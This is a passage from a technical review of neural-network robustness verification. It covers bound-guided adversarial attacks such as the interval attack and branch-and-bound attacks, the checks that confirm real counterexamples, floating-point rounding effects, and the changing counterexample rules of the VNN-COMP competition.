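Refinement reduces the number of subproblems on every benchmark, by 59.6% on acasxu and 65.3% on safenlp, a set of sentence classifiers. But it made the average run slower on three benchmarks, which have only two to five inputs, and plain input splitting was already fast on acasxu and linearizenn.

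Refinement added 155 counterexamples and only 13 proofs across the eight benchmarks, even though the paper presents it mainly as a way to speed up proofs.

A separate experiment on safenlp compared the candidate rule with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Within 50 iterations, the zonotope candidates exposed 647 violations, about two and a half times as many as FGSM's 257. The paper incorrectly describes this as 60.3% more.

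This is good evidence that the candidates are useful inside a search. It is weaker evidence that they help after a single failed certificate, because the count covers up to 50 rounds of splitting and refinement, each with new candidates. FGSM is also a weak attack to compare against, and the experiment did not include PGD.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is more informative because that tool typically runs PGD. On the same eight benchmarks, CORA found 892 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 905. The gap in proofs was much larger, with 724 for CORA and 842 for α,β-CROWN, and almost all of it came from safenlp. CORA ran on a laptop, while the α,β-CROWN figures come from the competition's more powerful servers. So with enough splitting and refinement, zonotope candidates can find nearly as many violations as a leading tool. CORA still uses this refinement, and it placed sixth of 13 tools in the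 2026 competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### Narrowing the input set with linear bounds

A linear bound w·x + b can narrow the search in the same way. The property holds wherever the bound is positive, so any violation must satisfy w·x + b ≤ 0. The α,β-CROWN Team uses this inequality to shrink the input box, and credits an earlier method, Contract-Simple, with using one output inequality to shrink a zonotope.

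For a single inequality, their closed-form rule gives the smallest possible box. It has a simple interpretation in terms of the candidate x* and the failed bound B. In pixel k, no violation can be further from the candidate than

−B/|w_k|.

In the example with y1 ≥ 3/2, the bound on 3/2 − y1 fails by 0.5 and both weights have size 0.5. Any violation is therefore within 0.5/0.5 = 1 of the candidate in each factor, which gives the same quarter-size box as before.

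The formula also shows why this works less well on images. Pixel k has a range of 2ε, which shrinks only if −B is smaller than 2ε|w_k|. With 784 pixels of equal weight, the bound would have to fail by less than 1/784 of its total variation over the ball for any range to shrink. A box is therefore most likely to shrink when the certificate nearly passed or when a few pixels have most of the weight. CORA's gain on the cora benchmark is surprising because those image classifiers have 784 or 3,072 inputs, and the published results do not explain it.

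Some of the loss comes from replacing the region with a box. For the property with y2 ≤ −0.1, the first constraint was β1 + β2 ≤ −0.4. The unstable ReLU's input is (β1 + β2)/2, so it is at most −0.2 at any violation. The ReLU is inactive throughout the region and outputs exactly 0, which proves the property. The box around the region lets both factors reach 0.6, so the ReLU still appears unstable.

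The α,β-CROWN Team's "complete clipping" recovers this information by bounding hidden neurons directly under the constraint. With one constraint, this requires optimising only one variable, whatever the number of pixels. On acasxu, shrinking the box (box clipping) reduced the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 3.1 million, and complete clipping reduced it to 1.5 million. The extra computation can make complete clipping slower overall. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, it produced fewer subproblems than box clipping but took 2,846 seconds instead of 1,194.

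Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, use the violation condition while computing the bounds, not just afterwards. Take the lowest value that pixel k can have at a violation. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, their method computes a lower bound on

x_k + γ·m(x)

over the whole ball. At a violation, m(x) is at most 0, so this expression is at most x_k, and the computed number is a valid lower limit for that pixel. The method tunes γ to make the limit as tight as possible. It treats hidden neurons in the same way, which means that later layers can tighten the ranges of earlier ones. If no input can satisfy all the resulting limits, the network is robust.

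The enclosure can be very accurate when there are few inputs. For a controller with a two-dimensional state, Kotha and colleagues enclosed the states that lead to a collision ten steps later. Their enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with about 4,021 times for the previous best method.

The gains for image robustness were smaller. On four handwritten-digit networks with 50 images each, adding the method to α,β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. On 116 difficult problems for an object detector with 167,000 neurons, it raised the number from 48 to 54. The computation needed to refine every layer this way grows with the square of the network's depth. For the object detector, Kotha and colleagues refined only the last two hidden layers.

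Such a region can also guide how to split the input space. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) split it along hyperplanes instead of one input at a time.

### Star sets and exact counterexample regions

A star set has the form c + V·α, where V holds the weights of the constrained factors α. Adding the condition a·y ≤ b to an output star is easy because it becomes one more linear constraint on α. The tool paper *NNV* (2020) gives this as an advantage of star sets over general polyhedra. With the condition added, a linear program can check whether any α satisfies all the constraints.

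Whether a solution is a real counterexample depends on how the analysis treated the ReLUs. Exact analysis splits the star at unstable ReLUs until the network is linear on every piece, so there are no error factors and the input and output depend on the same α. If a piece overlaps the unsafe set, every α in the overlap gives a real counterexample. Together, the overlaps from all pieces give the complete set of violations in the ball. Ladner and colleagues list computing this set as a feature of NNV, a verifier built on star sets.

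For the small network with unsafe set y1 ≥ 3/2, exact analysis splits the square of factors along β1 + β2 = 0. Each half contains a smaller triangle of unsafe inputs, and the two triangles together form the one found earlier. With n unstable ReLUs, exact analysis can produce up to 2^n pieces, which is more than a billion for n = 30.

Over-approximate analysis avoids the splits by giving each unstable ReLU a new variable for its output, constrained by the same three inequalities from the previous section's linear program. This is often tighter than a zonotope. For example, the inequality y ≥ 0 rules out y2 ≤ −0.1 immediately, whereas doing so with zonotopes took six enclosures. But the new variables can take values the real ReLUs would not produce at that input, so a point in the unsafe set is only a candidate counterexample. In the two-pixel example with c = 2.5, the candidate was spurious.

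The inputs in an unsafe star are real counterexamples if the analysis split every unstable ReLU on the way to that star. If it approximated even one, they still need to be run through the network to check them.

According to Ladner and colleagues, in competitions NNV first looks for counterexamples by running the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with increasingly precise over-approximations, and uses exact analysis last, where feasible.

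## Using bounds to start and steer an adversarial attack

A spurious candidate can still be a good place to start an attack. For the margin |x| − 0.5, one gradient step from the spurious candidate reached a violation. PGD already needs starting points, so adding the candidate to a batch of random ones adds almost no computation. Bounds over smaller regions can also steer the attack while it runs.

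### Why the starting point matters

PGD tends to end at the bottom of whichever dip it starts in. Let x be a single input between −1 and 1, with x0 = 0 and margin

m(x) = −x + 2·ReLU(x + 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2).

The margin starts at 1 on the left, falls to 0.2 at x = −0.2, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.2, and falls to −0.2 at x = 1. The violations are the inputs from 0.8 upward. Gradient descent with small steps from x0 moves left and gets stuck at x = −0.2, where the network is correct.

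The closed-form candidate does no better here. With DeepPoly's slopes, the bound over the whole ball is 0.2x − 0.4, so the candidate is x = −1, and descent from there also ends at −0.2.

A random start succeeds if it lands above 0.2, which happens 40% of the time, so a few restarts are enough. But if ten pixels each had to start on the right side, with a 40% chance for each, only about one start in 10,000 would succeed. Images have hundreds of pixels, so good starting points can be much rarer.

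### The interval attack

*MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that uses bounds to look for better starting points. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) developed it further. The attack relies on symbolic interval analysis, which encloses each output between two parallel linear functions of the input. The interval gradient is their common slope. For example, if the output lies between 2x and 2x + 3, the interval gradient is 2.

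In terms of the margin, the attack works as follows:

1. Start at x' = x0 and draw a small box around it.
2. Bound the margin over the box. As long as the bound proves the box safe, enlarge the box by a fixed factor and try again, but stop once its radius reaches half of ε.
3. Compute the interval gradient over this box and move x' in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Clip x' to the ball and run the network on it. If the network misclassifies it, stop.
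5. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with a small box around the new x'. After a fixed number of rounds, run PGD from x'.

In the example above, suppose the first box has radius 0.2 and each new one is 1.5 times as large.

| Radius of the box around x0 | Lowest margin the bound allows | Interval gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | +1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | +0.33 |
| 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

The bound proves the first two boxes safe but fails on the third. The slope there is negative, so x' moves right. With a step size of 2, it lands at 0.22, just past the hump, and PGD from that point descends to the violation at x = 1.

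The smallest box is too small to help because both ReLUs are stable in it. The interval gradient there equals the ordinary gradient, which points the wrong way. In larger boxes, the parallel lines give each unstable ReLU its average slope over its range. For this small network, the interval gradient is therefore the average slope of the margin across the box, and it changes sign once the box includes enough of the descent on the right.

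A box can also be too large. Wang and colleagues note that the relaxation error grows with the width of the box and can make the interval gradient point in the wrong direction. A wide box can also average out a narrow dip inside it. Growing the box only until the bound fails gives roughly the smallest region where a violation is still possible. Some relaxation error remains even then, so the interval gradient cannot converge to an exact minimum, and the attack needs to finish with PGD.

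The choice of bounds matters too. The 2019 paper suggests averaging the slopes of the upper and lower bounds for methods where the two are not parallel. DeepPoly's bounds on the box of radius 0.45 both have slope +0.44, so the average would move x' in the wrong direction. The 2018 pseudocode instead uses the gradient of the loss on the worst-case outputs, so the two versions may take different steps.

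### How much the interval attack gained

The 2019 experiments used three networks that classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. All three had undergone adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs that PGD has altered to raise its loss. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Wang and colleagues measured success on 1,024 random test images. CW is a gradient-based attack by Carlini and Wagner.

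| Network | PGD | CW | Interval attack | Relative gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1,024 hidden units | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43% |
| Fully connected, 10,240 hidden units | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 29% |
| Convolutional, 38,656 hidden units | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 61% |

The paper lists a 38% gain over PGD for the second network, but that figure is the gain over CW. *MixTrain* contains the same error. Correcting it lowers the average gain over PGD from the reported 47% to about 44.5%.

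The attacks had equal time only in the comparisons on the two fully connected networks. The interval attack ran for 20 rounds, while PGD and CW ran for about 7,200 iterations on the smaller network and 42,000 on the larger one. One round therefore took about as long as 360 PGD steps on the smaller network and 2,100 on the larger. The paper does not report how PGD's iterations were divided into restarts, which matters because a long run stuck in a local optimum gains nothing from extra steps.

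Earlier work on adversarial training had run PGD from 100,000 random points and reached similar losses each time, which suggested that no other attack using first-order gradients would do much better. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on two images. PGD found no violations from 100,000 starts, while the interval attack found more than 50,000 from the same number of starts. Random restarts can therefore miss violations that bounds help to find. The test does not show how often this happens, because both images came from those on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded.

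### Better random starts caught up

*mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) hosted a leaderboard of attacks on the public convolutional network. It lists the network's accuracy under each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% | November 2017 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% | November 2017 |
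| Interval attack | 88.42% | February 2019 |
| Square Attack | 88.25% | January 2020 |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% | February 2020 |
| Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | August 2021 |

The 7.2% success rate for PGD in the 2019 paper is close to the result of a single run. With 50 restarts, PGD succeeds on 10.4% of images, so restarts alone close most of the gap to the interval attack's 11.6%.

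By the time the leaderboard closed in 2022, seven other attacks had overtaken the interval attack. One was PGD with starting points chosen to make the network's outputs as varied as possible, and another was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The best result was only 42 images out of 10,000 ahead of the interval attack, but on this network, a better way of choosing random starts did at least as well as bounds.

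Neither the paper nor the leaderboard includes a test of PGD started from the closed-form candidate, so these results do not show how useful that candidate is as a starting point.

### Searching activation patterns

Bounds can also rule out parts of the search space. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on the inputs that produce this pattern, and a linear program can find the lowest margin among them. An attack can therefore search over patterns instead of inputs. Croce and Hein (2018) optimised directly over such linear regions in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*.

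*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses α,β-CROWN's bounds to guide this search. The attack fixes eight ReLUs at a time, which splits each subproblem into 256 smaller ones, and discards every subproblem with a positive bound. It randomly picks some of the rest to split further, with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 × bound), so a subproblem with a bound of −10 is about 2.5 times as likely to be picked as one with a bound of −1.

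A verifier usually splits the subproblem with the worst bound first, so it explores many branches without going far down any. The attack goes deep quickly instead, because it needs only one violation. It passes promising subproblems to a mixed-integer program (MIP) solver, which handles linear programs where some variables must be 0 or 1. Here, these variables encode which of the remaining ReLUs are active.

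The attack also uses near misses, which are inputs that other attacks have pushed close to a violation. If a ReLU has the same state in all the near misses, the attack can fix that state to give the solver a smaller problem. It also runs a local search that starts from the ReLU states of one near miss and lets the solver change only those that differ among the near misses. Some near misses come from α,β-CROWN, which at the time ran PGD from the solutions that its bounding step produced for each subproblem.

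The experiments covered the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues first ran two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts each, and then AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They kept only the hard instances, where every attack failed and the verifiers could not prove robustness. The baseline was an MIP solver working on the whole problem, and both methods had an hour per image.

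| Network | Hard instances | Violations found by MIP | Violations found by branch-and-bound attack | Average time, MIP → branch and bound (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 20 | 66 → 36 |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 32 | 2,210 → 167 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 3 | 989 → 55 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 1 | 867 → 96 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 6 | 1,852 → 108 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 938 → 66 |

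The averages exclude runs that hit the time limit. Six other attacks, some with larger budgets than usual, each found at most four violations on any of these networks.

The search found violations that strong attacks miss in only 88 of 3,200 hard instances. The other 3,112 remained undecided, and those images may be robust or may have violations that are even harder to find.

The bounds account for only part of the gain. Picking pieces at random found 8 violations on network A and 4 on network B. Using the bounds to pick them raised the counts to 16 and 6. Adding the local search around near misses, which reuses the results of ordinary attacks, raised them to 20 and 31. Most of the improvement on network B therefore came from the local search.

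Zhang's talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* lists the attack as part of α,β-CROWN.

### Steering a verifier toward violations

A newer method, ABONN, changes the order in which a verifier visits subproblems (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, 2025). If a subproblem has a negative bound B and a spurious candidate, it gets the score

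λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × B/B_min,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, B_min is the lowest bound, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The depth term reflects the fact that bounds tighten with each split, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to indicate a real violation. In large networks this term stays small unless λ is close to 1. After 20 splits in a network with 1,000 ReLUs, for instance, it is at most 0.02.

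ABONN favours branches with high scores but gives a bonus to rarely visited ones, so that one misleading bound does not dominate the search. It remains a complete verifier.

In the paper's example, the first split gives bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN explores the half with the lower bound first and finds a violation in one of that half's two pieces, which saves two bound computations. But the two bounds differ only slightly, and the small networks in the first section showed that a lower bound does not always mean a violation is more likely. Comparing bounds between pieces of the same problem is more reasonable than comparing them between different networks, but it is still a heuristic.

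On 552 problems, Fukuda and colleagues report speedups over existing verifiers of up to 15.2 times on MNIST and up to 24.7 times on CIFAR-10.

### Starting from an earlier search

The restricted-space attack in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gets its starting point from a previous, similar problem. The paper's method looks for pixels that can change without affecting the network's prediction. It lets more and more pixels vary and checks robustness each time, so consecutive problems often differ by a single pixel.

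The attack first runs PGD once from a random point in the full space, which takes little compute. If that fails, it takes the input where the previous search ended, usually a near miss, and varies only the newly added pixel or pixels. It runs the 128 short PGD searches described earlier, starting from both ends of the new pixel's range and from random values in between. With ε = 0.25 and one new pixel, these starts are only about 0.004 apart on average, so they cover the range almost completely.

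Bounds can influence the attack because the previous search may have ended at an input taken from the verifier's relaxation, although the attack does not follow the slope of a bound. The table shows the effect of adding the attack to an otherwise identical method. The first two columns give the average number of pixels for which the method found a counterexample, over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger one.

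| Network and data | Pixels, without | Pixels, with | Time without (s) | Time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer, MNIST | 135.2 | 157.7 | 1,041 | 728 |
| 3-layer, CIFAR-10 | 209.6 | 211.9 | 1,374 | 1,334 |
| 7-layer, MNIST | 151.3 | 196.3 | 9,116 | 5,407 |
| 7-layer, CIFAR-10 | 467.0 | 468.0 | 8,231 | 8,305 |

The attack helps a lot on MNIST and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. However, for small fully connected networks, average time fell from 275 to 55 seconds on traffic signs and from 111 to 25 seconds on CIFAR-10.

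People often check the same image at several values of ε. An input in a smaller ball is also in every larger ball around that image, so the input that came closest to being misclassified at one ε is a valid starting point for the search at the next larger ε. This requires an earlier search, so it doesn't help someone with a single failed certificate.

### When to use bound guidance

An ordinary attack should run before any bounds are computed. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) ran simple gradient attacks before α-CROWN on 512 MNIST images. The attacks found violations for 40% of the images, and the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. Skipping the bound computation for 40% of the images would explain such a large saving only if those images took more than ten times as long to bound as the others. But the attack phase took only 0.08 seconds, so it was worth running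 anyway.

Zhang and colleagues' results support the same order. On the six networks in their table, ordinary attacks found violations for 13,430 images, and the branch-and-bound attack added 88, less than 1% of the total. Those ordinary attacks used hundreds of restarts, so a single short PGD run does not justify moving on to a method that needs more computation.

Closed-form candidates that turn out to be spurious can still be used as starting points for PGD, alongside random ones. Taking them from several competing classes and slope settings makes the starting points more varied. If PGD finds no counterexample, the next step is to run more restarts from varied points or use a stronger standard attack such as AutoAttack.

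The interval attack is harder to recommend now because each round needs new bounds around a new point, and later attacks did better without them on the public MNIST network. It may still be worth trying on a small, adversarially trained network where repeated PGD runs keep ending at the same positive margin, since information about the slope over a wider region could help there.

The branch-and-bound attack makes sense when each undecided image matters, for example when measuring exactly how robust a safety-critical network is. It often takes minutes per image, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only when simpler attacks have failed on an input and the network is small enough for current verifiers. Its search can also continue from the near misses of earlier attacks, so the inputs with the lowest margins are worth saving even if none is a violation.

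## Confirming that a candidate is a real counterexample

A candidate may come from a closed-form rule, a linear program, a zonotope or an attack, but it needs the same checks in each case:

1. The input lies in the allowed set and in the valid data range.
2. The original network, not its relaxation, runs on the input.
3. The output breaks the original specification.
4. The violation survives rounding to the stored format, which for most images means 8-bit pixels.
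5. The violation also appears when the network runs in its deployment environment.

An input that passes checks 1 to 3 refutes the property as written. Checks 4 and 5 test whether the deployed classifier can make the same mistake.

### Why one run can refute robustness but not prove it

These checks need to run the network itself, not the enclosure, because both real and spurious candidates violate the property in the enclosure. Exact star analysis and the inner region of a zonotope guarantee real violations only under exact arithmetic, so inputs found with either method still need to be run through the network.

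Robustness is a claim about every input in the ball, so a single violating input refutes it. If all the candidates turn out to be harmless, the rest of the ball is still unchecked.

A confirmed violation also overrides a claimed proof. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes an error in the verifier Marabou that the α,β-CROWN team helped to uncover. On a benchmark of vision transformers, Marabou passed its problems to a commercial solver, Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even where people expected a counterexample.

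### Checking that the input is allowed

Closed-form candidates can easily fail this check because they lie exactly on the edge of the ball, where rounding can push them outside. For example, if ε is 0.1, a pixel with value 0.5 can move to 0.6. The closest number to 0.6 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is roughly 0.60000002, so the pixel changes by slightly more than 0.1 and a strict check rejects the candidate.

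One remedy is to search a slightly smaller ball. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) ran some attacks with the radius reduced by one part in 100,000, and none of the adversarial inputs fell outside the original ball. The reduction hardly affects the margin, so it matters only for candidates that barely violate the property.

Murray also measured distances in exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. For an L2 ball, this means comparing the squared distance with ε², which avoids a square root. For an L-infinity ball, comparing each pixel's change with ε is enough.

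The valid data range needs its own check, because a ball around a dark pixel may include negative brightness. Other data can have stricter rules, such as a field that must be a whole number. If the verifier's input set omits such a rule, a candidate may refute the property as written but be an input the system could never receive.

### Running the original network

Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX file format and properties in the VNN-LIB language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a solution to a query as a set of values for the network's inputs alone. Running the network on those inputs gives the outputs. The check should therefore not use the hidden and output values that a linear program returns.

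The outputs a verifier reports are not reliable evidence either. In the 2024 competition, tools had to submit the input and output of each counterexample. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from ONNX Runtime's, a standard program for running ONNX networks. According to Brix and colleagues, the organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

The run that checks a candidate should include every step from the stored data to the final scores. An image classifier usually converts whole-number pixel values to a continuous range before running the network, and an error in this conversion can create or hide a violation. Verification can also start from a modified network. Roy and colleagues point out that people have had to merge several networks into one file to express some properties, so the file they verify differs from the files they deploy.

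Some verifiers make this run part of their search. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, Neurify, which tests the candidates from a linear solver this way.

Counterexamples from exact solvers need this check too. The same paper reports that, on one property of a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a rounding bug made Reluplex return spurious counterexamples for two safe networks and stop early. Reluplex is complete in theory, so its counterexamples should always be real. Since both networks were safe, each returned input must have been either outside the allowed set or harmless, and checks 1 to 3 would have exposed the error.

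### Comparing the output with the specification

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. If class 0 is correct and class 1 is the competing class, the file contains the condition that score 0 is at most score 1. A result of "satisfiable" therefore means that the solver has found a violation, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

Ties need an explicit rule. A tie is a violation under the definition m(x) ≤ 0, but *No Soundness in the Real World* counts an input as safe if the correct class shares the highest score. Software often breaks ties by picking the lowest-numbered class, so the predicted label may still be correct when m(x) = 0. Checking the scores is therefore safer than checking only the label.

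### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

Searches usually treat brightness as a continuous number between 0 and 1, but an 8-bit image has only 256 levels, spaced 1/255 apart. Rounding an adversarial example to these levels can stop it from being misclassified.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner searched for adversarial examples without requiring whole-number pixel values, then rounded the result and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked. If rounding weakened an attack too much, they searched nearby whole-number images. They expected rounding to make adversarial examples only slightly worse, but warned that it matters more when the changes to the image are small. Rounding rarely affected a one-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by 0.1.

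Later tests found much larger losses. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) compared the success rates of 20 open-source attack tools before and after conversion to whole-number pixel values. Conversion lowered the success rate of 14 tools, and the gap exceeded 50% for eight of them. In the worst case, success fell from 100% to 10%. Adjusting the input parameters could not prevent or reduce the loss for ten of the 14.

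For a closed-form candidate in an L-infinity ball, the effect of rounding depends on whether ε is a whole number of levels. If ε is 8/255 and the original image has 8-bit pixels, every corner of the ball is already a valid image. If ε is 0.1, each pixel may move by up to 25.5 levels. The change has to be rounded down to 25 levels, because 26 would put the candidate outside the ball. This loses about 2% of the change and raises the linear bound at the candidate by about 0.02·ε‖w‖₁. If ε is 0.005, rounding cuts the change from 1.275 levels to 1, a loss of about 22%.

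If ε is below 1/255, or about 0.0039, the original is the only 8-bit image in the ball. A violation elsewhere in the ball still refutes the property over continuous inputs, but no 8-bit image can represent it.

Rounding each pixel separately can push an image out of an L2 ball. Murray's search corrects this by moving the pixels that have changed most back one level at a time until the image is inside the ball again. It rounds and corrects the image after every PGD step, then runs the 32-bit network on the result, so it can find a violation at an intermediate step even if the final image doesn't cause one.

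If rounding removes the violation, the candidate still refutes the property over continuous inputs. Whether that counts as a real failure depends on the application. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) note more generally that a counterexample can violate the written specification without being genuine to an expert in the field. It is best to report the results with and without rounding and say which inputs the system can receive.

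### When the margin is close to zero

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its value. Suppose the last step in computing a margin is

100 + 0.000003 − 100 − 0.000002.

The exact answer is 0.000001, which is positive, so the network is correct at this input. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 100 are about 0.0000076 apart, so adding 0.000003 to 100 in 32-bit arithmetic gives 100.

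| Arithmetic | Order of the sum | Computed margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any | 0.000001 | Correct |
| 64-bit | Left to right | 0.000001 | Correct |
| 32-bit | Left to right | −0.000002 | Violation |
| 32-bit | 100 − 100 first | 0.000001 | Correct |

The sign changes with both the precision and the order. With other numbers, rounding could instead hide a violation that exists in exact arithmetic.

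Users rarely choose the order of operations. *TAO* (2025) lists three causes of varying results in deployed networks: sums whose order affects the result, software that merges several operations into one, and changes in how the hardware schedules operations. Batch size can also change the order, so an image may get slightly different scores alone and in a batch.

Rounding can also affect individual activation functions. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the 32-bit version of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), sometimes decreases as x grows, which never happens in exact arithmetic.

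Under the standard error model, the worst-case rounding error for a sum of 784 products in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.00005 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but they can grow as later layers multiply them. In an ordinary small network, rounding is therefore unlikely to produce a margin of −0.3, but it could easily produce one of −0.0000001.

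A simple test for rounding error is to evaluate the network on the candidate in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If the two margins differ by much less than their distance from zero, rounding probably doesn't affect the verdict. If the margins have opposite signs, a few more PGD steps from the same input may find a clearer violation. The 64-bit result helps diagnose rounding error, but if the deployed network uses 32-bit arithmetic, its actual output is the 32-bit result.

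### Why the deployment environment matters

*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a guarantee for exact arithmetic, or for one computing environment, may fail in another environment. None of the well-known verifiers it tested, including DeepPoly and the branch-and-bound version of β-CROWN, accounted for every way a deployed network might carry out its calculations. Using exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not solve this, because the result still describes the network computed in exact arithmetic rather than the deployed one.

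The test networks were built for this purpose, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary networks. Murray's experiments are better evidence of this. They used a certifier that computes with exact fractions and bounds how quickly the margin can change with the input. Its certificates hold for the network in exact arithmetic, so any violation must come from rounding in the network's own computation.

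Murray found such violations for three ordinary image classifiers, but only in L2 balls with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. No two 8-bit images are that close together. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a PGD search over 8-bit images refuted no certificates. After Murray altered the networks' weights, the same search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates at those radii, even though each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

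For ordinary networks, rounding therefore seems unlikely to matter unless the margin is very small. But the evidence is limited, because this certifier is conservative and most images it certifies have more margin than they need. A verifier with tighter bounds can also certify images closer to a violation, where rounding is more likely to change the result.

Arithmetic can also differ between environments that use the same number format. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero in both 32-bit and 64-bit runs and has no supported way to turn this off, although the effect is minute.

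VNN-LIB 2.0 requires a number type for each input and output. A type such as float32 means the property is about the network's floating-point behaviour. The type "real" lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and whoever writes the property accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network.

### How the verification competition changed its rules

The annual competition scores thousands of answers, including some to problems whose correct answer isn't known. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be correct. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation has to support it with a valid counterexample.

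The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they decided to publish two sets of results, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. One set required an exact violation when the organisers reran the input, and the other allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

The choice greatly affected how many answers counted as wrong. In the regular track, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 62 incorrect results without the tolerance and 495 with it. Both counts include missing counterexamples.

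| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance | Proofs credited, no tolerance → with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 → 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 → 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 → 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 → 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 → 1,072 |

All 433 additional errors were proofs that had counted as correct without the tolerance. A looser test accepts more counterexamples, and each of these can overturn another tool's proof. The affected tool lost 160 points for each reversal, 10 for the proof and 150 as a penalty. Only fifth and sixth place switched in the overall ranking, partly because one tool accounted for 382 of the reversals.

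A tolerance can also make two contradictory answers look correct. Suppose x may range from 0 to 1, the margin is 1.00005 − x, and the property is that the margin stays positive. The smallest margin is 0.00005, at x = 1, so the property is true and a tool can correctly prove it. But if the check lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, another tool can submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is −0.00005. The check would accept this counterexample, although it is valid only for the enlarged range.

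The 2026 competition removed the tolerance on inputs. The organisers ran each submitted input in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on the processor of the machine type that the tool's team had chosen. Ladner and colleagues describe how the new rules classify the results:

| Input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can it overturn a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the exact limits | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
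| Within the exact limits | Violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Outside the exact limits | Any | Not a valid counterexample | No |

In the example, x = 1.0001 is no longer valid. A tool could still submit x = 1, where the margin of 0.00005 is within the output tolerance, but it and the tool with the proof would each get 10 points. The output tolerance is 100 times larger than in 2025, yet it can no longer cause a correct proof to be counted as wrong.

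The organisers kept this tolerance because rounding can make a real counterexample narrowly fail in the reference run. They acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference run also uses finite precision, so it may differ from the exact network that many verifiers analyse. Fixing the software and hardware makes the verdict reproducible, but inputs extremely close to the boundary may still get a different verdict on other setups. The 2025 report suggests looking for counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

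Someone checking their own network has an easier task than the organisers, because they can use the deployment environment as the reference and don't need to award partial credit. An input that violates the property only when a tolerance is allowed is a near miss and should not be recorded as a confirmed counterexample.

### What to record

A short record lets someone else repeat the result:

- **Input:** the original and altered inputs in their stored format, plus the exact values given to the network. Printed decimals need at least nine significant digits to reproduce a 32-bit number.
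- **Property:** the type of ball, ε, the data range, the correct and competing classes, and the rule for ties. If there is a VNN-LIB file, keep it and note its version.
- **Network:** the model file, a checksum to identify it, the ONNX version if it applies, and the code that prepares the input.
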